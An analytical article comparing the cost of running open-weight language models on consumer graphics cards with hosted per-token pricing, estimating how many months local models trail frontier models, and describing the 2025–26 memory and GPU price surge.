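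Keeping a graphics card fully used takes a lot of traffic. *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, from the US insurer GEICO, explains this using Little's law, under which the average number of requests in progress equals the number arriving per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. Keeping 128 short requests in progress on the RTX 5090 would take about 27 new ones every second. Someone who asks one question a minute and waits ten seconds for each answer has an average of one-sixth of a request in progress. GEICO compares running your own model to renting a car, which costs the same per day whether or not anyone drives it, and paying per token to taking a taxi.

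Hosting companies can also fill quiet periods with work that isn't urgent. Doubleword, which hosts Qwen3.8-27B, charges $3.00 per million output tokens for an immediate answer but $1.50 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

Even a well-used card may not be cheaper than hosted use. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates the monthly volume at which a GPU billed by the hour would cost the same as hosted tokens. The GPU would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to match a hosted price of $0.60 per million, and 14.9 billion to match $0.15. Its measured capacity was 288 million tokens a month when in use 70% of the time. These figures imply a bill of more than $2,200 a month, much more than a consumer card costs to run, so the comparison is more relevant to renting hardware than to owning it.

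Discounts further lower the price of hosted tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) notes that comparisons based on list prices for output make self-hosting look more competitive than it is. Providers may charge a tenth of the normal input price for text the model has recently read, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and about half price for work that can wait.

### One person with one card

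Suppose one person runs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* puts the model's weights at about 17 GB when quantised to four bits, so the bandwidth formula gives a maximum of 106 tokens a second. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and the whole computer draws 500 watts, a million tokens take 2.78 hours and use 1.39 kilowatt-hours. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.21.

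This is many times what a busy card uses. When Knoop and Holtmann ran Gemma3-27B, a model of the same size, on two RTX 5090s with 32 short requests at once, the cards used 0.16 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. That measurement covers only the graphics cards. They estimate that the rest of the computer would add 20–40%, which explains only a small part of the difference.

The cost of local use depends on the model and the length of the conversation. If a long context slows the model to 60 tokens a second at the same power, a million tokens cost $0.35. A mixture-of-experts model costs less to run. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) reports 200–250 tokens a second from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an RTX 5090 limited to 400 watts. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the card's electricity would cost $0.07–0.08 per million tokens.

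The fairest comparison is with the hosted price of the same model. In late November 2026, OpenRouter listed 23 hosts for Qwen3.8-27B, charging between $0.449 and $3.20 per million output tokens. The average price customers paid, weighted by each host's share of traffic, was about $2.08 per million output tokens and, because of caching, $0.07 per million input tokens. The cheapest host ran at 104 tokens a second, no slower than the home computer.

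For someone who generates a million output tokens a day, the break-even times are:

| Hosted alternative | Price per million output tokens | Saving per day | Break-even with card at $1,999 | Break-even with card at $6,599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, cheapest host | $0.449 | $0.24 | 23 years | 75 years |
| Qwen3.8-27B, average paid | $2.08 | $1.87 | 2.9 years | 9.7 years |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $39.79 | 50 days | 166 days |

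A million tokens a day is heavy use for one person, since the card would take nearly three hours to generate them. At 100,000 tokens a day, which is still about 75,000 words, every break-even time is ten times as long. Even running around the clock and producing 8.64 million tokens a day, the card would take more than 13 months at the current price to become cheaper than the average host. The table also leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, which a new buyer may need.

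Counting input tokens would make the comparison somewhat more favorable to local use. A coding agent, which reads and edits files over many steps, may read 20 tokens for each one it writes. That would add about $1.40 to the hosted bill for every million output tokens. Even if reading input cost nothing locally, the break-even time against the average host would fall by only about two-fifths.

Expensive electricity can eliminate the saving. Knoop and Holtmann put business electricity rates in Germany and Italy at around $0.40 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the home computer uses $0.56 of electricity per million tokens, more than the cheapest host charges for the same output.

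Claude Fable 5.2 is much more capable than Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing their costs exaggerates the savings from buying a card. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2, while the testing company Vals AI recorded 0% for Qwen3.8-27B. Many tasks don't need that much ability. In Gillin (2026), *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, the head of one software company likens using frontier models for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street". But people who find Qwen3.8-27B good enough can also rent it from a host, and those who need a frontier model will still need it after buying a card. Vercel, which sells access to hosted models and so has an interest in this argument, makes the same objection to most cost comparisons. It puts the price of hosted open-weight models at about a seventh of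 frontier prices, and the prices on OpenRouter support its argument.

A monthly subscription is harder to compare because it doesn't charge by the token. As a rough guide, someone who cancelled a $20-a-month plan would need more than 27 years to recover $6,599.

### Cheaper cards and cards people already own

A smaller new card doesn't help much at current prices. The RTX 5080 has a list price of $999, but its price had reached $2,000 by late October (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). Its 16 GB of memory is also slightly too little for the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B.

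Old cards are a better prospect. *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (Bartlett, 2026) gives a median price of $300 for a used 12 GB RTX 3060, based on 107 sales. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports that this card runs the new Qwen4-35B-A3B at 34 tokens a second. The model's 35 GB download includes an 11.5 GB lookup table that can stay in system memory.

At that speed, a million tokens take just over eight hours. If the computer draws 250 watts, the electricity costs about $0.31, which is more than on the RTX 5090 because the slower card runs for longer, even though it draws less power. At a million tokens a day, a $300 card would pay for itself within two years if the hosted price were more than about $0.72 per million tokens. For an RTX 5090 bought at $6,599, the hosted price would have to be more than about $9.25.

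Someone who already owns a suitable card saves money from the first token. At the average price on OpenRouter, the RTX 5090 owner saves $1.87 per million tokens, or about $680 a year at a million tokens a day and $68 a year at 100,000 a day. InsiderLLM measured 127 tokens a second for Qwen4-35B-A3B on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. At that speed and 500 watts, electricity costs about $0.16 per million tokens.

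A graphics card someone already owns is free only if they would keep it anyway, for gaming or video editing. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 at launch and now uses it only for language models could probably sell it for more than they paid and buy years of hosted tokens with the money. Leaving a computer on all day to answer occasional questions also adds a cost that the price per token does not include. If the computer draws 100 watts while idle, the electricity costs $0.36 a day, which is more than local use saves on 100,000 tokens.

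### A small firm

Sharing a card among employees spreads its cost, but even an office may not use it fully. For example, a firm might use Qwen3-8B to answer questions about its own documents, with about 8,000 tokens in each request and 500 in each answer. At the hosted prices above, each request costs roughly $0.0006, two-thirds of it for processing the input. On an RTX 5090, electricity for the graphics card would cost about $0.000015 per request, based on Knoop and Holtmann's measurements.

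Local use is therefore around 40 times cheaper per request once the firm has the card. But if the staff ask 1,000 questions a day, the firm saves only 60 cents a day. At that rate, it would need nine years to recover the card's list price and 30 years to recover the current price of $6,599. An automated system that kept eight requests in progress around the clock could handle nearly 70,000 a day and save about $42 a day. The firm would then recover the list price in 48 days, or the current price in a little over five months.

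Long documents are a stronger case for local use than Knoop and Holtmann suggest. They warn that such work multiplies break-even times by five to 30, but they compare the electricity used per output token with a hosted price that weights input and output prices equally. Here the model processes 16 input tokens for every output token, and the hosted provider charges for all of them. A provider that discounts recently processed documents would weaken this case.

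Labour can cost a small firm more than electricity. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running models, lists people alongside hardware and software among the main costs of self-hosting. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a technology start-up that spent $325 a month on commercial AI. A local model replaced work worth about $88–117 a month and cost $10–30 a month to run, saving $58–107 a month. At that rate, recovering the current price of an RTX 5090 would take five to nine and a half years. If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, one to two hours of maintenance a month would use up the saving.

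The start-up found that sending work to the local machine was harder than expected. It had to build its own monitoring, which took engineers away from commercial projects, and employees had to think about which model suited each task. It kept its commercial models for difficult work and gave simpler tasks to the local one.

Caktus, the software consultancy where McNulty and Copeland work, had other reasons for running models locally. It wanted to keep clients' code on its own network, build local AI features for clients with sensitive data, and depend less on other companies' policies, rate limits and price changes. Some of its clients forbid third-party cloud AI entirely, which rules out hosted models for that work at any price. In May 2026, Caktus bought a workstation with an RTX 5090 and a 96 GB professional card. The RTX 5090 handles one request at a time, so Caktus gives up most of the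 savings from batching on that card. McNulty and Copeland acknowledge that building and maintaining the system takes extra work, and they don't claim that it saves money.

### Who saves money and who pays for privacy

Local use saves money for people who already have a suitable card and want to do things a small model does well. It can also save money for a business with a steady stream of automated work, such as sorting messages or extracting data from documents, if it has someone to look after the machine. For most other people who would have to buy hardware at today's prices, a hosted open-weight model is cheaper. Many companies seem to have chosen that option. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of tokens passing through Vercel's service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These are hosted models, so the rise doesn't measure how many people run open-weight models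 at home.

A lawyer or therapist may still have good reason to buy a card for privacy or control. If they generate 100,000 tokens a day and replace a $6,599 card after four years, they would spend about $1,660 a year, including electricity, compared with $76 at the average hosted price. Keeping the work on their own machine would therefore cost nearly $1,600 more a year, before any resale value. A host that keeps no records may be enough if they only want to prevent anyone from storing their prompts, but not if they need to work offline or keep exactly the same model for years.

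High graphics card prices discourage new buyers but do little to limit use by people who already own one. A gamer with an RTX 5090 can generate another million tokens for about 20 cents, whether or not a hosted service would have accepted the request.

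## Measuring how far local models trail the best models

Even when a local model saves money, it is weaker than the best hosted ones. Analysts often express the difference as a capability lag, meaning how long after the best models a local model reaches the same level of performance. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the open-weight model's release date. T is the earliest date when any closed model scored at least as high on the same test.

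EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, is an open-weight model that the South Korean company LG released on 15 July 2025. Its weights take up 18 GB at 4.5 bits each, so they fit on an RTX 5090. It scores 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first closed model in the table to reach 74% is OpenAI's o1, which scored 75% and came out on 5 December 2024. The lag between the two releases is 222 days, or 7.3 months.

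A small change in the score can change the estimated lag a lot, because the best closed models improve in jumps. If EXAONE had scored 76%, the first closed model to match it would have been o3-mini, released on 30 January 2025, and the lag would have been 5.5 months. A lag based on one model and one test is therefore only a rough guide.

### Epoch's estimate for a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch smoothed out these jumps by comparing trends instead of single models. It took the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card at 4 bits per weight. The limit was 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out. Epoch fitted one line to these models' scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, then measured the average time between the lines.

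| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |

Epoch concluded that a single gaming card could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The four results overlap because the Artificial Analysis index included GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena is the most different of the four and showed the longest lag, although the gap was narrowing there too, with small open models improving by 125 points a year and the leading models by 80.

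The size limits assume a context of 8,000 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it answers. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise its estimate for the key-value cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, so EXAONE would not fit. Newer designs with smaller caches reduce this problem. Epoch also left out models that run partly from ordinary memory, and says including them would shorten the lag modestly.

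### Open-weight models of any size

The lag is often shorter when the comparison includes open-weight models that need a data-centre server. Most estimates of this kind use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026 it estimated four months, or eight points, for the period since January.

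The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The open-weight model met this standard if it scored higher in only 5% of the simulations Epoch ran to allow for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The eight-point gap in scores fits the six-month figure better, because Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes eight points about seven months of progress.

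Open-weight models trail by longer in some skills, such as cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of the index made up of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, scored about as high as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, after measuring six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

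None of these figures applies to a home computer. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up more than 400 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. The three-month estimate and Epoch's estimate of 6 to 12 months also use different tests and different definitions of catching up, so subtracting one from the other does not give the extra lag from running a model at home.

### An estimate for late 2026

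The August 2025 estimate is the only one for consumer hardware in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work through October 2026. The same subtraction gives a rough update for models that fit in 32 GB.

| Local model and release date | Score | Closed model at about that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 25 February 2026 | 144.9 on ECI (May 2026 version) | o3, 16 April 2025 | 10.3 months |
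| Qwen3.8-27B, 14 August 2026 | 153 on ECI (later version) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 8.6 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 14 August 2026 | 52 on the Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | about 5.3 months |

The first row uses Epoch's own scores, though for a hosted model that Epoch identifies as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Epoch's range for this model's score is 141 to 151. The best closed models passed 141 in December 2024 and 151 in November 2025, so the range, taken literally, allows any lag from 3 to 14 months. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because an error in the index may raise or lower the scores of this model and the closed models together.

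The scores in the second row come from a comment on the technology forum Hacker News, as reproduced in *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026), an article on Local Model Watch, a Japanese site about local models. Opus 4.5 scores 152, one point below Qwen3.8-27B. It may not have been the first closed model at that level, because in Epoch's May table it was almost exactly level with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If the two are still level, the lag is just over 12 months.

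Looking up the other closed models in the May table isn't a safe way to settle this, because Opus 4.5 had 149.9 points there and has 152 in the later scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch also changed the statistics behind the index during 2026.

The third row compares Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-5.4 indirectly, through GLM-5.2. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that the model scored one point below GLM-5.2. In June, yaroslavvb had found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4. Qwen3.8-27B therefore reached roughly the level of GPT-5.4, or slightly below, about five months after GPT-5.4. The Artificial Analysis index also gave the shortest lag in Epoch's 2025 study.

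A new model on a 32 GB card trails the best models by about nine months as a reasonable central estimate, but anything from five to twelve months is plausible. This range is close to Epoch's for 2025, so there is no good evidence that the lag in months has changed much.

These lags are measured on the day a model comes out, and they grow until a better local model replaces it. By early December 2026, Opus 4.5 was a year old, so someone still using Qwen3.8-27B was about a year behind. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B slightly ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, with 306 points to 303 on a newer index. That ranking contains no closed models, so it can't be used to measure a lag. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December, may be a larger improvement.

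The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the scores from Hacker News are on the same scale, the best closed models gained 22 points in the year after Opus 4.5, compared with an earlier rate of 14 points a year. Qwen3.8-27B was then 21 points behind, compared with the eight-point gap Epoch measured in May for open-weight models of any size.

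### What the scores leave out

Someone running a model at home may not get the performance its score indicates, because the model may have needed long reasoning to reach that score. Qwen3.8-27B generated 160 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. At 100 tokens a second, one request at a time, an RTX 5090 would need more than 18 days to generate that many. With less reasoning, the model is faster but weaker. Its score on the newer index falls from 303 at the highest reasoning setting to 283 at the lowest, and to 262 with reasoning turned off, which is about level with the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

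A combined score can also hide a specific weakness. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, with a combined score of 42 each. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, the Qwen model scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A much larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Small models have less room to store facts, and Artificial Analysis says that extra reasoning can't make up for this. A user may see no difference from GPT-5 when asking a local model to rewrite a paragraph, but could get a made-up answer, stated confidently, when asking about an obscure medicine.

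Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns in its August 2025 study that this is more likely with small open-weight models, so their real lag may be somewhat longer than measured. Epoch AI also acknowledges that such tuning can lead the ECI to overestimate some models, even though it combines many benchmarks.

Private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, are harder to train for. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, found open-weight models 8–10 months behind on the private ones and 4–6 months behind on the public ones. By that measure, public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Each measurement was the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a target score. The targets on each benchmark were usually five percentage points apart, which gave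 about 110 measurements in total. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

Part of the difference may come from the companies that host the models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use an outside host that promises not to store prompts. If that host sets the model up badly, it will score lower than it should. Such faults can be hard to notice, and they would make the lag look longer, especially on private tests. Running a model at home avoids this problem, but users can still get worse results through their own setup, for instance by choosing a poor quantised version.

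The data have other weaknesses. Several of the "private" benchmarks are only partly private, and some closed developers have had access to questions, which would raise their models' scores and make the lag look longer too. Many of the older scores come from the developers. Claude Opus 4.7 first chose which measurements to include, and the human analysts overruled some of its choices.

The comparison covers open-weight models of any size, so it doesn't provide a correction for models that run at home. If the same ratio applied to them, the seven-month lag Epoch found on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro would become about 13 months. Applying the ratio to the nine-month estimate would make less sense, because the ECI includes more than public tests. But the comparison still suggests that nine months is more likely too short than too long.

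### How many tasks need the best model

A lag of nine months doesn't matter to someone whose work an older model could already do. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much everyday use local models can handle. They ran more than 20 local models on eight kinds of processor, using a million real chat and reasoning queries. For each query they recorded whether the answer was accurate and how much time and energy it took. Their main measure, intelligence per watt, is accuracy divided by the power the hardware draws.

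Together, the local models could answer 88.7% of the queries accurately, though the share varied by subject. That figure assumes each query goes to a model that can answer it, but a user can't know in advance which model that is. The best single model could accurately answer 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period. Data-centre chips running the same models still delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local processors.

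These percentages slightly overstate what a typical gaming PC can do. The study counted any model with up to 20 billion active parameters as local, including mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b that are too big for any gaming card. It also weighted every query equally, but a programmer who sends 90 easy questions and ten hard ones a week might pay for a subscription only because of the hard ones.

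Smaller and less formal tests from 2026 also suggest that local models can do a lot of routine work. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compared two local Qwen models with a hosted open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 25 tasks such as researching start-ups and summarising articles. Another model graded the answers out of nine. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek both scored 8.0, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 7.9. The local models took seven to ten seconds per answer, and DeepSeek took about one. The test included no frontier model, so the tasks may have been too easy to separate the three.

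Daily users describe a similar division of labour. Willison quotes Georgi Gerganov, who created the popular local-inference program llama.cpp and used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks". In the discussion that Local Model Watch describes, a blogger had cut back on paid subscriptions because Qwen3.8-27B could handle nearly all of their work. Others disagreed, and one said the model got stuck in loops of second-guessing itself. An engineer who designs radio and signal-processing systems found open-weight models far behind on the core work and used them only for supporting jobs, such as short Python scripts.

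### Long agent tasks

*Intelligence per Watt* used single-turn queries (one question, one answer), so its percentages don't carry over to agents that work through a task in many steps. Small differences in accuracy can become large over a long task. Suppose a model can't recover from mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, but at 99% per step, it finishes only 37% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, though a weaker model may also be worse at noticing them.

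AISI's cybersecurity results fit this pattern. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On longer exercises, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was then seven months old. These results cover one model in one field, and GLM-5.2 is far too large to run at home.

The evidence on models that fit on home hardware is mixed. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5-27B 55 points on its index of agent tasks and GPT-5 at medium effort 46, although the two were level overall. Gemma 4 31B, which also fits on a 32 GB card when quantised, solved 36% of hard tasks in a computer terminal, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort. Small models had therefore overtaken an eight-month-old frontier model on this kind of work, in at least some of its settings. But developers have an incentive to train for public rankings like these, and beating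 GPT-5 is much easier than matching the best models of late 2026, as Qwen3.8-27B's score of zero on Terminal-Bench-Science shows.

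## Forecasting when a capability will run on consumer hardware

When a new capability appears in a frontier model, a regulator may want to know how long it will take to reach a gaming PC. A simple estimate adds two delays to the date when the capability first appeared:

date on home hardware = date at the frontier + open-weight lag + time to shrink

The open-weight lag ends when a developer releases the weights of a model of any size with the capability, and the time to shrink ends when a model with the same capability fits on a home machine. Researchers have measured several of the trends behind these delays, but their estimates differ widely.

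### Why small models keep improving

Better training methods let a small model do what once took a larger one. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tracks "capability density", or ability per parameter. Among 51 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model released a year later needs about an eleventh as many parameters to get the same scores.

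Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower rate when they measured cost instead of size. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of achieving a given benchmark score with open-weight models fell about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this rate on graduate-level science questions, so even the upper end is well below elevenfold. The density and price estimates can both be right, because density doesn't count the extra reasoning a small model may have to write before each answer to match a larger one, or the much longer training it may have had.

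Developers now train small models on far more data than they did in 2023. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens that year, or about 290 per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, or about 1,900 per parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens per parameter rose nearly 16-fold in under two years. However, each extra trillion tokens improves a model of fixed size by less than the one before.

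Small models have improved much less at remembering facts than at reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on factual questions. Accuracy at a given size rose by less than two percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from zero. It would have risen by about 15 points a year if factual knowledge had followed the same trend as reasoning. Larger models did know more, with accuracy rising by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A forecast based on reasoning tests will therefore be too early for any capability that depends on knowing many obscure facts, unless the local model can look them up.

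Distillation gives developers another way to catch up. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, accuses six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of their terms of use. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also allege that Alibaba, whose Qwen models many people run at home, used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' software engineering.

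The agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, and that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show it is the core of these companies' strategy. But forecasters need to know how many months distillation saves, and they can't work that out from the scale of the campaigns. It is also puzzling that the list of models DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out about seven months after R1 and could at most have influenced later updates.

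Memory has grown much more slowly than models have improved. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB in 2020 and 32 GB in 2025, an increase of about 7% a year. Nearly all the recent progress in what gaming cards can run has therefore come from better models.

### Cheaper tokens for everyone

The same improvements make hosted models cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other benchmark scores, the price fell between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, though Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

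Gundlach and colleagues give a lower range for frontier models, five- to tenfold a year. They estimate that better algorithms contribute a factor of three and cheaper hardware a factor of 1.3, or about four combined. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 for competition and other causes. A hosting company's customers can benefit from all of these, but someone who already owns a graphics card benefits only from the better algorithms.

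This makes buying a card look worse than it does in a break-even calculation that assumes constant prices. An RTX 5090 owner who generates a million tokens a day with Qwen3.8-27B saves about $680 a year compared with paying the average host. If the cost of work of the same quality falls by two-thirds each year, both at home and on a hosted service, the saving falls to about $227 in the second year and $76 in the third. The total saving never exceeds about $1,020, half the card's list price, however long the card lasts. The owner saves more if they use improved models for harder work, which would have cost more on a hosted service.

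People who always want the best model benefit little from this fall in prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices for the cheapest class of models halved in 1.1 years, while flagship prices barely fell. Each new flagship can do more for about the same price per token, but it may also use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer.

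### Access and performance

If efficiency helps everyone, small developers can catch up with what the leaders did earlier while the leaders move further ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

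In one example from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold drop each year. The table assumes that the cost of training language models also falls fourfold a year, and that a model with some capability X costs $1 billion to train today. The last column also assumes that the leading laboratory doubles its spending every two years, the historical rate that Pilz and colleagues cite.

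| Years from now | Cost of training a model with X | What a fixed $1 billion budget buys, at today's efficiency | What the growing budget buys, at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $250 million | $4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| 3 | $16 million | $64 billion | $181 billion |
| 5 | $1 million | $1 trillion | $5.8 trillion |

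A company with $63 million can train a model with X after two years, and a university group with $1 million can do it after five. By then, the laboratory can train a model that would cost nearly $6 trillion at today's efficiency.

Open weights let someone with a gaming PC avoid the $1 million training cost, because a developer has already paid it. Pilz and colleagues treat the release of weights as a separate way for capabilities to spread. The user is limited instead by the graphics card's 32 GB of memory, and the two effects apply to memory as well. Each year, X needs less memory and the same card can run better models, but a data centre with 50 times as much memory can also run better models. Local models can therefore keep overtaking older frontier models without ever catching up with the current ones.

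The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost nothing to their accuracy. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues more generally that models run on a fixed budget will eventually come close to the best ones. A policy brief on this work (MIT IDE, 2026) attributes the convergence to diminishing returns, in which each extra dollar of training buys less improvement.

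The evidence for late 2026 doesn't show such convergence in overall ability, since the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and the best closed model had grown to about 21 points on Epoch's index. *Meek Models* measures how well models predict text, and a small difference in prediction error may still matter a lot in a long programming task. Some tasks will stop benefiting from better models much earlier than others. A local model may already rewrite an email about as well as anyone needs, while a better model can still find more flaws in a large program. A forecast should therefore name a particular capability or test score.

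### The memory shortage of 2025–26

In early November 2025, most graphics cards were selling at list price, but memory was already getting more expensive because manufacturers were moving factory capacity to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. That left less capacity for graphics memory and for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. TechSpot reported that a popular 32 GB kit of DDR5, the current type of desktop DRAM, had risen from about $125 to more than $250 in a few weeks. An older type of graphics memory had risen from about $2.50 to $3.30 per gigabyte.

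When memory costs rise, card prices rise by more. Nvidia sells the graphics chip and memory to card makers as a package and adds its margin to both. At the 60% margin TechSpot assumes, $10 of extra memory cost adds $25 to the price of the package.

Prices then rose much faster. *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites the market research firm TrendForce, which recorded a 90–95% jump in DRAM contract prices, the prices large buyers pay, in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese financial news report *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (东方财富网, 2026) gives further rises of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. TrendForce forecast smaller rises of 58–63% for the second quarter and 10–15% for the fourth. Either set of figures implies that prices rose roughly five- or sixfold over the year. Retail prices are consistent with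 this. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the average 32 GB kit at about $675 in late November and still rising.

The RTX 5090 was hit especially hard. TechSpot (2026) tracked the cheapest card in stock in the US until August, and the November figure is the lowest price at one large retailer:

| Date | Price of an RTX 5090 in the US |
|---|---|
| List price at launch, January 2025 | $1,999 |
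| February 2026 | $3,500 |
| July 2026 | $3,980 |
| August 2026 | $4,900 |
| Mid-November 2026 | $6,599 |

In September, US online retailers ran out of the RTX 5090, and some resellers asked as much as $9,500 for one, according to *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* (Tom's Hardware).

Memory costs explain only part of the rise in the card's price. At $3 per gigabyte, its 32 GB of memory would have cost Nvidia about $96 before the shortage. If memory prices rose fivefold, the extra $384 would add about $960 to the card's price at a 60% margin, or around a fifth of the $4,600 increase since launch. Scarcity and demand from AI users probably account for much of the rest, so the card may stay expensive even after memory gets cheaper.

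The smaller RTX 5060 Ti shows the price of extra memory more directly because it comes with either 8 or 16 GB. The 16 GB version originally cost about $50 more, but by August 2026 the difference in the US was $230. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35% in three months.

Manufacturers nevertheless brought out PCs with more memory. AMD's new "Gorgon Halo" chips support up to 192 GB, up from 128 GB, and can give 160 GB of it to the graphics processor. AMD advertises that the top version can run a model with 300 billion parameters. At exactly four bits per parameter, that model would take up 150 GB, leaving little room for context. The memory is no faster than before, at about 256 GB a second, so these machines mainly suit mixture-of-experts models.

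Other buyers had fewer high-memory options or had to pay more for them. Nvidia raised the price of the 128 GB DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February without changing its specifications. Apple withdrew the 512 GB version of its Mac Studio desktop, raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade and later removed several other high-memory options. As a result, the largest model that could run on a new Apple desktop became smaller, at least for a while.

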